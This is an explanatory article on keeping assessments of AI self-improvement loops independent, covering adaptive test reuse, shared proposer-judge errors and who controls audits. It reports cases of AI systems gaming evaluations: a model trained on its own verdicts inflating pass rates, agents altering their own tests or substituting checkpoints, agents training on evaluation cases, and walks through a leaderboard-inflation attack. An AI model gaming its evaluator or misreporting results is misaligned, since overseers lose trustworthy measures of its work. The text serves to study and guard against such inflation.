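# Keeping assessments of AI systems independent: repeated access to evaluators, and errors that proposer and evaluator share

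## What makes an assessment of an AI system independent?

Developers assess an AI system by giving it tasks and scoring its output. Outsiders use the score to learn what the system can do, and developers increasingly use it to guide further development. A program tries a change, a test scores the changed system, and the result determines whether the change is kept and what the program tries next. When a system proposes changes to itself in this way, the process is called a self-improvement loop. An assessment is independent, broadly speaking, when its result depends on the system and its makers only through the quality of the system's work. This condition is harder to meet in a loop because the same test is used many times, and the grader is often another language model trained on much the same text as the model under test.

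Research on such loops has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers, and the quarterly output in its main search rose from single digits in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. The survey identifies the evaluator, meaning whatever supplies the score, as the bottleneck in every branch of the field. It reports that loops do well where a proof checker or a program's tests can settle whether an answer is right, and degrade where a model has to judge the answer, though it presents this as a pattern noticed across papers, not a measured law. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes 123 rounds of a loop in which an agent developed skills for a robot. It argues that the tests and acceptance rules determined what the loop learned more than the agent did, and that a strong optimiser finds the evaluator's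 errors before it learns to do the task.

### One loop, followed through

In a hypothetical case, a shop uses a language-model agent to answer customers' questions about its terms of sale. The agent works from a page of written instructions, which it may rewrite. Each rewrite is tested on 500 customer questions. A second language model, the judge, reads each question with the agent's answer and marks the answer right or wrong. The agent keeps the new page only if it earns more right marks than the old one. Either way, the agent sees the score before writing its next version. After 99 rewrites, the score has risen from 74% to 79%, and the shop wants to know whether its customers now get better answers.

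*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides a self-improvement loop into diagnosing a weakness, proposing a revision, evaluating it and putting it into effect. One example is SICA, a coding agent that edits its own code and prompts. Over 15 self-edits, its success rate on 50 software-repair tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. With 50 tasks, a score near 53% has a standard error of about seven points, and choosing the highest score favours lucky results. These effects are far too small to explain a 36-point gain, but most gains in this field are much smaller.

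In the shop, the agent is the *proposer*: it produces the changes that someone or something must judge. The judge model is the *evaluator*, a role that a person, a reward model (a network that scores outputs during training) or a test set with a fixed scoring rule can also fill. The 500 questions form the *evaluation set*. What the shop cares about is *true quality*, the agent's average performance over all the questions customers might ask, correctly judged. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, write a closely related quantity as

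V(A) = E[s(A, W)], with W drawn from Q,

where A is the system, Q the whole range of tasks, W a single task from that range and s the score, between 0 and 1, that A earns on it. Their V takes the scoring rule s as given. True quality, as the term is used here, also requires that s be correct, and the difference matters a great deal once the grader can be wrong.

*Inflation* is the score on the evaluation set minus true quality. A *false promotion* occurs when the agent keeps a rewrite that did not raise true quality. The agent has *adaptive access* to the evaluator because it queries the evaluator repeatedly and can base each query on earlier results.

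Anchors and audits are checks from outside the loop. An *anchor* is a case whose correct judgement comes from a source independent of the loop and which the loop never sees. For example, the shop's lawyer could write the correct answers to 60 additional questions, and the shop could keep the questions and answers from both the agent and the judge. An *audit* is a check of the agent or the judge whose results do not flow back into the loop, such as a yearly review by an outside firm. Results can easily flow back without anyone noticing. If the shop uses the lawyer's 60 questions to decide which of two instruction pages to keep, those questions become part of the evaluation set. Pu and colleagues therefore want separate data for developing a change, accepting it and reporting on it, with the reporting results withheld from the search until the run ends.

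### Three senses of the word

Statisticians, reliability engineers and accountants each mean something different by "independent". An assessment can satisfy any two of these meanings and fail the third.

To a statistician, a test is independent if whoever chose the proposal had no information from the test cases. Sun and colleagues assume this when they require the evaluation set to be independent of the proposer's random choices and development data, and of the starting system. Suppose the shop's lawyer replaces the judge and grades all 500 answers without a mistake, while an outside firm runs the test and guards the records. Then no one has improper control over the grader, and the grader has no errors for the agent to share. The statistical condition still fails from the second rewrite onwards, because the agent has seen a score and its next proposal depends on which 500 questions were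 in the set. Statisticians call this dependence adaptive, and it means that a page of instructions can win because it suits those questions.

Published studies often lack this kind of independence. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that 60% evaluated the result on tasks that had not been used to select anything. An AI assistant did most of the classification for that figure. In a random sample checked by human readers, the share was 45%, which is probably more accurate.

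In the engineer's sense, an evaluator is independent if its mistakes are unrelated to the proposer's. Suppose the shop tests its agent once, on 500 fresh questions, and a firm that answers to a consumer association grades the answers with its own judge model. The shop lets customers return at most three items without a receipt, but both models take "at most three" to mean fewer than three. When a customer with exactly three items asks, the agent turns her away and the judge marks the answer right. No test question leaked and nobody pressured the firm, but the two models made a *shared error*, which the test recorded as a success. *False Frontiers* (2026) measures how often this happens as false agreement, the fraction of judged cases in which the proposer and evaluator agree on the same wrong answer.

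How much such a link costs depends on the correlation between the two sides' misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for the chance that a fault escapes both the system and its auditor. If each misses it with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

Pr(both miss) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p).

If the proposer and the evaluator each miss a fault with probability p = 0.1, and their misses are uncorrelated, one fault in a hundred escapes both. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, 5.5 in a hundred escape. At ρ = 1, ten in a hundred escape, because the evaluator catches nothing that the proposer missed.

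Keeping the proposer and evaluator apart does not bring ρ to zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Knight and Leveson's study of 27 programs that people had written separately to one specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later theoretical work explained this by some inputs being hard for everyone. Zhou (2026) found something similar in language models. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes training a model on grade-school mathematics problems, with the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy against an answer key that the judge never saw stayed near 0.20. Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low, and with reasoning switched on the gap was much smaller, around 0.1. The training also gave the model adaptive access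 to its judge, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of shared error. Zhou then showed the wrong answers to judges from two other model families, which had taken no part in the training. A panel that required all three families to agree still accepted 55% of them, so using a judge from a different supplier is evidently not enough to make an assessment independent in the engineer's sense.

In accounting, independence depends on who controls the auditor. A shop might test an AI agent with fresh questions and a judge whose errors are unrelated to the agent's. But if the shop runs the judge on its own premises, repeats the test when a result disappoints, and publishes only the runs it likes, the published figure can mislead even if every mark is sound. The assessment also lacks this kind of independence if the agent can write to the file that holds the scores or choose which version of itself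 is tested. Pu and colleagues cite an incident of roughly this type, the unauthorised substitution of model checkpoints in PostTrainBench, a benchmark for agents that train other models.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade control over an audit on a scale from self-review up to an auditor whom another party appoints and pays, and they grade separately whether the system under audit could have altered the evidence. In practice, audits tend towards the lower end of the control scale. Most of the audits that *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews had no external, independent auditor, and more than half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. In self-improvement loops, the system can control its own evaluation directly. In 14 of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those 14 report no fixed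 outside reference for the changes.

Published definitions tend to cover only part of what makes an assessment independent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng require unused tasks and a grader that doesn't share the systematic errors of the judge used in development, but they don't address who controls the assessment. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade control, shared technical components and whether evidence can be altered, but none of their three scales measures whether someone had already tuned the system on the test questions. An audit could therefore fully satisfy either set of criteria and still lack independence in the sense covered by the other.

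### What more test cases repair, and what they leave alone

The obvious remedy for a doubtful test is a bigger one. Whether it helps depends on which kind of independence has failed, and for the statistical and the error sense a little algebra shows why. Following Chen, Zhu and Zheng, write the score of a version c as

r(c) = u(c) + b(c) + ε(c),

where u is true quality, b is the evaluator's systematic error on that version and ε is the luck of the draw, which depends on the questions that happened to be in the set.

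The luck in a score, ε, shrinks as the number of questions grows. At a score of 74%, its standard deviation is about 2 points on 500 questions and 0.2 on 50,000. Selection magnifies this luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop that tries 99 proposals, none better than the original, will on average accept about four of them and finish about 2.5 standard deviations above its starting score. On the shop's 500 questions that comes to 5 points, equal to the whole climb from 74% to 79%. On 50,000 questions it would be half a point. The calculation assumes that each version's luck is independent, but versions that face the same questions share much of their luck, so the shop's real figure would probably be lower. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call it a reference point, not a bound. Still, using a hundred times as many questions reduces this source of inflation to a tenth.

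Adding questions does not reduce b. Suppose 4% of customers' questions depend on an "at most" rule, and the agent gets all of them wrong but the judge marks its answers correct. True quality is then 70% and the expected score is 74%, whether the test has 500 questions or 50,000. Now suppose a rewrite fixes the misreading. True quality rises to 74%, but the judge marks the corrected answers wrong, so the score drops to 70% and the agent discards the rewrite. On a small test, chance variation on the other questions might occasionally give the better version the higher score. This almost never happens on a large test, so adding questions makes the agent more likely to discard the better version.

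Fresh questions do no better if the same judge grades them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that when an audit shares a fraction λ of the development judge's systematic error, and its remaining errors average out to zero, then

expected audited gain = expected true gain + λ × (expected change in b).

The formula does not include the number of questions. If agent and judge share the same misreading from the first version to the last, b does not change, and the audit measures the *gain* correctly even though it overstates the *level* throughout. The measured gain is wrong when the loop moves towards answers that the judge wrongly accepts, or away from answers that it wrongly rejects. This can happen even if the judge never changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an evaluator whose criteria drift from one that is fixed but biased,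 and either can distort which changes survive. The paper also raises the risk, without measuring it, that revising an evaluator on outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots.

The "at most" misreading comes from an experiment in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026). The experimenters planted it in a small language model by fine-tuning. The model then wrote programming tasks, each with a program to solve it, and the experimenters ran the programs to get the answer key. Because the model had written its misreading into the programs, the key repeated the mistake on all 431 tasks where they could check it. More tasks from the same source would have had the same fault. After training on those keys, the model gave the true answer in at most 3% of samples on questions that expose the misreading. The experimenters then took the key from programs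 written by a copy of the model without the planted error, and after three rounds the share of true answers had reached between 23% and 58% in four runs. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the 431 out of 431 result is close to true by construction. They also note that a key-writer known to be free of the error amounts to a teacher, so the recovery is an upper limit on what a differently sourced key can do. A developer that doesn't yet know which rule its models misread has no such teacher.

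## Why does repeated testing on the same cases inflate a score?

Even if the shop's judge never makes a mistake, the score can climb without any gain for customers. Sun and colleagues trace false promotions in such a loop to three sources: picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, and adaptive dependence, which means that later candidates depend on earlier results on the same cases. A standard statistical correction handles the first two but not adaptive dependence, which can do far more damage.

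### Picking the best and testing often

Suppose the agent writes eight new pages at once, and none is better than the current one. If the random errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will be, on average, 1.4 standard deviations above that page's true quality, so the page the shop keeps will look nearly three points better than it is. Fresh questions in every round would not prevent this, because the shop picks the winner after seeing the scores.

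Repeated testing causes errors even when each round has only one candidate. Suppose the shop accepts a rewrite only if luck alone would produce a result that good less than 5% of the time. Each useless rewrite then has a 5% chance of being accepted. With 20 useless rewrites, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 99 rewrites, it is more than 99%.

The usual remedy for both is to count the tests and demand more of each. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons, so 99 rounds with eight candidates each would leave 0.05/792 for a single comparison. A candidate must then beat the current page by about 3.8 standard errors instead of 1.6. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the general form of the guarantee. For k proposals and n cases,

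Pr(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

The factor k accounts for repeated testing, and because of the exponential, the margin of error grows only slowly as k increases. On 10,000 cases, and with 95% confidence, a single score lies within 1.4 points of true quality, a thousand scores all lie within 2.3 points, and a million all lie within 3.0.

All of these proposals can be tested on the same 10,000 cases, because the inequality doesn't require the tests to be independent of one another. But someone must have written the list of proposals without any information from the cases.

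### Proposals built on earlier scores

A loop has no such list. Suppose the shop's twelfth page includes a new instruction for the agent to quote the relevant clause, and the score rises by six marks. Two of those marks reflect a real improvement, and four come from questions that happened to suit the new wording. Because the score rose, the agent keeps the instruction in every later page. When page 13 is tested on the same 500 questions, its score includes the four lucky marks again, plus any new luck. On fresh questions, those four marks would, on average, disappear.

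If the agent writes a page f without information from the evaluation set S, the expected score of f on S equals f's true quality. If f depends on S, this equality no longer holds, and neither does the inequality above, which relies on it.

When proposals depend on earlier scores, the correction is still valid if it counts every proposal that *could* have come up, but the resulting bound is too loose to be useful. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that if b bits suffice to write down all the feedback so far, the proposer has at most 2ᵇ possible next proposals. A score on 500 questions can take 501 values, so k scores allow 501ᵏ histories. The error bound depends on the logarithm of the number of proposals counted, which grows in proportion to k here but only like ln k for a fixed list. If the shop had written its 99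 rewrites in advance, the inequality would put every score within about 9 points of the truth. If each rewrite may depend on all the earlier scores, the same calculation gives almost 80 points.

Sun and colleagues count the possible histories of a loop that reveals only which candidate it promoted. With eight candidates per round and three promotions in the first ten rounds, there are 120 × 8³ = 61,440 possible histories after only 80 comparisons. A valid correction has to divide the permitted error among all of them. This is feasible when feedback is that sparse, and some protective mechanisms rely on it.

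### A score of 60% from pure guessing

Blum and Hardt construct a proposer that knows nothing about the task and still scores well. Their example shows that repeated testing can actually inflate a score. The upper bound of 80 points doesn't show this on its own, because the counting behind it may be crude. They had in mind machine-learning competitions where contestants submit lists of answers and a public leaderboard shows each list's score. The version below differs slightly from theirs and is easier to calculate.

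For example, a test might have n = 1,000 yes/no cases. The proposer fills in k = 100 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every case, submits them all, and sees only each sheet's total score.

A random sheet gets 500 cases right on average, with a standard deviation of √1000/2 ≈ 16 cases. As a fraction of the set, that is 0.5/√n, or 1.6 points. Whenever a sheet scores below half, the proposer flips it, turning every yes into a no and every no into a yes, so that 490 right answers become 510. After flipping, each sheet leads 50% by the absolute size of its original deviation. For a normal distribution the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected lead per sheet is therefore

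0.8 × 0.5/√n ≈ 0.4/√n ≈ 1.26 points.

Finally, the proposer takes the majority answer among the 100 sheets on each case and submits these answers as sheet number 101. On any one case, each flipped sheet is right with probability 0.5126, independently of the others. On average, 51.26 of the 100 sheets are right, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is wrong when fewer than 50 are right, and 50 is only 1.26/5 ≈ 0.25 standard deviations below the average, so the normal curve gives the majority about a 60% chance of being right. Sheet 101 therefore scores about 60% on the set. Its true accuracy is 50%, because the scores gave the proposer no information about cases outside the set.

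While k is small compared with n, the same steps give a score of about 1/2 + (1/π)·√(k/n). A proposer that merely keeps its best single sheet does much worse:

| Random sheets tried | Best single sheet | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The column for the best single sheet shows only the inflation from testing often and picking the best result, and it hardly grows. The rest of the vote's lead comes from adaptive dependence, which correcting for the number of tests doesn't expose. On 1,000 cases, a 10-point lead is more than six standard deviations, so a tester who multiplied the probability of getting it by chance by 101 would still put it below one in ten million. The correction is valid for the 100 random sheets, which the proposer could have written down in advance, but not for the last sheet,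 which depends on the earlier scores.

In the original version of the attack, the proposer discards the sheets that score below half, and with these numbers its vote would score about 57%. Blum and Hardt prove that the lead is of order √(k/n), and that it remains when the evaluator rounds its scores, provided the rounding error stays below 1/√n. For 1,000 cases that limit is about three percentage points, so reporting whole percentages would not stop the attack. They also ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted for the leaderboard. The final list had a strong lead on the leaderboard but was right only about half the time on the other 8,000 labels.

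The attack needs very little adaptivity. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) points out that in attacks of this type only the final combining step depends on earlier scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) notes that a number of queries proportional to the sample size n, all chosen beforehand, can be enough to reconstruct nearly the entire sample from exact averages, and one further query can then exploit the reconstruction. Severe inflation therefore doesn't require a long self-improvement loop, since two rounds can be enough if the first is large.

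Repeated testing can inflate a score even when nobody intends to cheat. In a simulation known as Freedman's paradox, an analyst selects the variables that look significant, then fits a regression to them using the same data. The regression shows significant relationships even when none exist. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that standard significance levels don't account for the other analyses the analyst might have run had the data looked different.

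### How fast the error grows

With constants omitted, the largest error among k scores on n cases is of the order

When an evaluator answers k queries using the same n cases, the largest error in its answers grows roughly as √(ln k / n) if the proposer fixed the queries in advance. If the proposer instead chooses queries based on earlier answers, and the evaluator reports the plain average on the set each time, the error can grow roughly as √(k / n).

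For n = 10,000 cases and k = 1,000 queries, the formulas give about 0.03 if the queries are fixed and 0.32 if they are adaptive. These values indicate only the scale of the error. The voting attack, for example, has a constant of 1/π, so it would gain about 10 points here rather than 32. The formulas do capture how the error grows with the number of queries. Holding the error steady while doubling the queries from 1,000 to 2,000 requires about 10% more cases if the queries are fixed and twice as many if they are adaptive. Reducing the adaptive value at 1,000 queries to the fixed one would take roughly 1.4 million cases instead of 10,000.

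Zrnic and Hardt (2019) note in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* that √(k/n) is the error one would get by splitting the n evaluation cases into k groups and using each group once. In the worst case, then, if a proposer queries 10,000 cases 1,000 times, each result is no more accurate than one from ten fresh cases.

### Can the evaluator answer more cleverly?

Instead of reporting the plain average, an evaluator could round it, add noise, or refuse to answer some questions. Hardt and Ullman (2014) prove in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that even then, no evaluator that runs in a reasonable amount of time (polynomial in the number of cases, n, and the size of each) can stay accurate on more than about n³ adaptive queries. The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as does most of cryptography. If the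 queries are fixed in advance, plain averages stay accurate for a number of queries almost exponential in n.

Their proof describes a proposer that works out which cases the evaluator holds. It uses a fingerprinting code, a tool that lets a film distributor trace a pirated copy to one of its buyers even when several buyers have blended their copies. Here the hidden cases correspond to the buyers, and the evaluator's answers correspond to the pirated copy. As long as the answers are accurate, about n² queries expose one hidden case. The proposer then leaves that case out of its queries and starts again. After almost n rounds, or about n³ queries in total, it knows nearly the whole set and can easily find a query on which the known cases differ greatly from the population. Encryption prevents the evaluator from learning anything from a query beyond its values on the cases the evaluator already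 holds.

Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit from n³ to n². It can't fall much further, because efficient evaluators that add calibrated noise to their answers can handle about n² queries. For the shop's 500 questions, n² is 250,000, ignoring constants, so 99 rewrites are far below the limit. The hardness theorem rules out a perfect evaluator for unlimited use, but it doesn't show that a short loop can't be protected. The risk of inflation in a short loop comes from using naive averages.

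*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proposer with unlimited computing power can make any evaluator without private randomness fail after roughly n queries. In the simplest form of the attack, the proposer simulates the evaluator on every evaluation set the evaluator might hold, then asks a question for which any acceptable answer rules out a good share of those sets. Against proposers with ordinary computing power, deterministic evaluators can match randomised ones if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

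An evaluator can avoid the n² limit by releasing less information. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, notes that competition organizers often need to know only which model is best so far. The hardness theorem does not apply to an evaluator that reports this and withholds accurate scores for everything else.

### Why an ordinary proposer may do less damage

The worst case assumes a proposer that remembers every result, uses them all in the best possible way, and aims only to make the score wrong. Theorists assume this because an evaluator that stays accurate against such a proposer stays accurate against any other, as *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) explains. But an evaluator that fails against this proposer won't necessarily fail against others. Knowing that a hostile proposer can inflate a score by ten points therefore doesn't help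 much in predicting what a proposer trying to improve the product will do.

The early hardness proofs also assumed that the attacker knows the population the cases were drawn from, which a real proposer doesn't. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) removes this advantage and still proves hardness, though under stronger cryptographic assumptions. A capable attacker may therefore succeed even without knowing the population. The remaining reasons for optimism are how ordinary proposers behave and the tasks they work on.

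Repeated testing can inflate a score less if the proposer forgets past results. Zrnic and Hardt model a proposer for which each new query multiplies the influence of a past result by at most λ. For single-number queries, and with a suitable method of answering, the error after t queries on n cases is of order √(K·ln t / n), where K = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ). At λ = 0.5, K equals 1 and the error is on the same scale as for fixed queries, which is 0.03 in the example with 10,000 cases and 1,000 queries. At λ = 0.9, K is about 22 and the scale rises to 0.12. At λ = 0.99, the formula gives more than the worst-case 0.32, so it provides no useful bound. Zrnic and Hardt show that some standard optimisation methods, including forms of gradient descent, forget in this way. A language-model agent that rereads its complete log of scores before every rewrite probably doesn't, so the result gives little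 assurance for such an agent.

Proposers may also use the evaluation set sparingly, which Blum and Hardt suggest as a reason why reuse sometimes does little harm. If a developer uses it only to check whether the latest version is well above the previous best, most tests reveal almost nothing that could shape the next proposal.

The number of possible answers also affects how quickly a score can be inflated. When there are only two, a proposer that learns one is wrong knows the other is right. With m possible answers, ruling one out usually doesn't reveal the right one, and Feldman and colleagues prove that a proposer starting without knowledge of the answers then needs at least about m times as many queries for the same inflation. In practice the proposer has some knowledge, which helps it narrow down the plausible answers but also leaves fewer doubtful cases on which to gain. Feldman and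 colleagues tested attacks on ImageNet, a benchmark of 50,000 test images in 1,000 categories, starting from a model that was right about 75% of the time. Their most effective attack concentrated on the images about which the model was least certain and on its top guesses for each. It inflated the score by about 3 percentage points after 5,000 queries. With as many queries on 50,000 yes/no cases, the random-guessing attack would gain about 10 points.

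Feldman and colleagues consider such sophisticated attacks unlikely to happen by accident, but they note that the combining step resembles boosting, a common technique that merges many weak predictors into a strong one. Something similar can easily happen in a self-improvement loop when an agent merges the instructions from all its above-average pages into a new page. The agent is then weighting its guesses by their scores, much as the vote does. Some of those instructions will be real improvements, which the coin-toss sheets never contained, so the new page may well be better than the old one. But its score on the same 500 questions will still tend to overstate the improvement.

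## How large is the inflation in practice?

People have reused some test sets for years, and two large studies from 2019 found that ordinary proposers caused little or no inflation in scores. The inflation is often more than ten points in recent experiments where language models rewrite their own instructions and each version is kept or dropped based on a small set of cases.

### Test sets that survived years of reuse

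For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10. Researchers had been tuning image classifiers on both benchmarks for almost a decade. The team took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They then tested models from that period on the old and new images.

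Every model did worse on the new ones, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. This looks like heavy inflation, but there are other possible causes. In terms of accuracy, Recht and colleagues split the drop as follows:

old score − new score = (old score − quality on old-type images) + (quality on old-type images − quality on new-type images) + (quality on new-type images − new score).

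The first bracket is inflation. The second is positive if the new images are harder, and the third is sampling luck, which is at most about one point with 10,000 images. A single model's two scores can't separate inflation from difficulty, but a series of models can. If years of tuning had inflated the old scores, the later models, with more tuning behind them, should have lost more on the new images. They lost less. On ImageNet the fitted line was

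new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so a ten-point gain on the old images came with an 11-point gain on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either benchmark.

Harder photos could easily account for the drop. Recht and colleagues drew three versions of the new ImageNet set from one pool of correctly labelled photos. The versions differed only in how readily human labellers had picked each photo as an example of its category. Average accuracy varied by 14 points between them, and the models slightly beat their original scores on the version with the most readily picked photos. The paper acknowledges that the slope would look the same if tuning had inflated every model's original score by the same few points. The study is therefore strong evidence that the progress was real, but weaker evidence that the individual scores were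 right.

Competitions on the platform Kaggle avoid the problem of one test set being harder than another, because Kaggle splits each test set at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and the private part settles the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In 33 of the 34 that used plain accuracy, public and private scores followed each other closely. The organisers of the other competition confirmed that its two parts weren't comparable samples.

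The best submissions are the most likely to have adapted to the public part, so Roelofs and colleagues examined the top 10% separately. In the four most active accuracy competitions, these submissions' public and private scores differed by about one point at most, and not always in the expected direction. A speech-recognition contest drew 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public cases. With so many more queries than cases, the worst-case theory would allow a nearly worthless leaderboard, yet the top submissions did slightly better on the private part. Many separate teams made those submissions, which is very different from one proposer that remembers everything. Deviations were larger where a public set had only 90 cases, and where about 4,000 recordings came from just seven people.

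Reuse still had some detectable effect. Differences too large to be due to chance were more common than expected, especially among the top submissions, although similar models submitted by different teams may explain some of that. Individual contestants can also do worse than the average suggests. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, a 2020 review, reports that one team in a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data tuned its parameters semi-automatically to the public score, led the public leaderboard and finished eighth. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that enters AI agents in old Kaggle competitions, grades them against the private leaderboards because its developers saw enough overfitting of this kind on the public ones.

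### Strategies that fit into a few words

Feldman and colleagues' many-answer effect and Zrnic and Hardt's forgetful proposers explain part of this. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer another explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, which they tested on AI agents. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but typically keeps only a short list of familiar choices, such as an architecture, an optimiser and a batch size. A list that short can hold little information about the quirks of particular test cases.

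The counting argument from above applies here to the final product instead of the history of feedback. If a description of the strategy can be turned into a model without looking at the evaluation set again, the correction has to count only the possible descriptions, no matter how many scores the proposer saw along the way.

To test the idea, Bertran and colleagues had a Claude-based agent improve models on eight datasets, from census records to language modelling. Each classification task had an evaluation set of at least 5,000 cases. Whenever the agent reached a new best score, a second agent summarised its strategy in 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, given only the summary and the training data, came within 5% of the original result or beat it at 38 of 41 such points. With an empty summary, it did no better than the first agent's first attempt, so the 32 tokens conveyed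 the strategy. In one language-modelling run, 16 tokens were enough, but performance collapsed with eight.

On all eight datasets, agents that learned only whether each new model beat the previous best did as well on held-out data as agents that saw the full score. In these runs, the scores on the five classification tasks differed from held-out accuracy by at most 1.9 points.

The counting argument alone is too weak to explain such a small gap. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token message and 5,000 cases, it guarantees only that the score lies within about 20 points of the truth. Bertran and colleagues concede that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely while real summaries use a narrow technical shorthand. The bound also covers only the model rebuilt from the summary, not the original. The experiments are more persuasive, especially the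 one in which they tried to make the explanation fail. On several tasks with smaller or noisier data, they gave agents direct access to the evaluation cases and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 measurements, the score was more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the agent had trained on the evaluation cases. None of those 38 gains could be reproduced from a 128-token summary, though the same test also wrongly flagged six of the other 64 measurements.

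### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a loop much like the shop's. A language model works from a written instruction. In each round it sees a few of its mistakes and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a fixed evaluation set. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out cases. They wrote down their hypotheses before the first run. They took the mistakes from a separate pool, so that the number of evaluation cases affected only the judging.

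The main runs used small Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and lasted 20 rounds, with eight runs per setting. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 (Banking77) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). All figures are in points:

| Task and model size | Inflation, 16 cases | Inflation, 64 cases | Inflation, 256 cases | Held-out gain, 16 cases | Held-out gain, 256 cases |
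|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Increasing the number of cases from 16 to 256 reduced inflation, and the reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. More cases also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on the other two tasks. A loop's own record can be misleading. In the Banking77 runs with 16 cases, the recorded score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy did not change.

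### Luck in choosing the best of four

Hu and Tang explain the size of the effect with a model from statistics. Each candidate's measured gain is its true gain plus two errors. All candidates in a round share one of them, because they face the same current version on the same cases. The other, with standard deviation e, belongs to the candidate alone. If the true gains vary between candidates with standard deviation s, the best-looking of K candidates overstates its gain on average by

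κ · e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for K = 4. The formula assumes fresh cases, on which the shared error averages out to zero.

The curse is worst when the loop has few improvements left to find, because the candidates then barely differ. For example, e is about 5.6 points on 16 cases with a typical amount of noise. If the true gains vary by 7 points (s = 7), the winner looks 3.6 points better than it is. If s is 1 point, the overstatement is 5.7 points, and only 3% of the winner's apparent lead over its rivals is real. On 256 cases, these overstatements shrink to 0.3 and 1.2 points.

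Loops also accept a winner only if it appears to beat the current version, which inflates recorded gains further when most proposals are harmful. Suppose a rewrite is truly worse by one standard error. It usually loses, but when it wins, luck has added 1.5 standard errors on average, so the loop logs an improvement of half a standard error for a harmful change. Most proposals in these experiments were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of candidates improved on the version they would replace.

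With this condition added, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points for changes accepted in the first round on 16 cases, and Hu and Tang observed 9.1. The close match is partly luck, since the prediction was off by four to six points in some settings. Changes accepted later were compared with a version that had itself won on the same cases. For these, the model predicted an overstatement of 9.7 points, but the loops overstated by only 5.2.

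### A lucky incumbent is hard to replace

Hu and Tang tentatively explain that shortfall by *lock-in*. A candidate's measured gain is its score minus the current version's score, so any luck in the current version's score counts against new candidates. Suppose six of the right marks for the shop's current page are luck. A rewrite that would get four more marks on merit but doesn't inherit the luck scores two marks lower, and the agent rejects it. A rewrite that keeps most of the old wording may inherit the luck too, which would remove the obstacle. Hu and Tang treat lock-in as a hypothesis because it is unknown how much of the luck candidates inherit.

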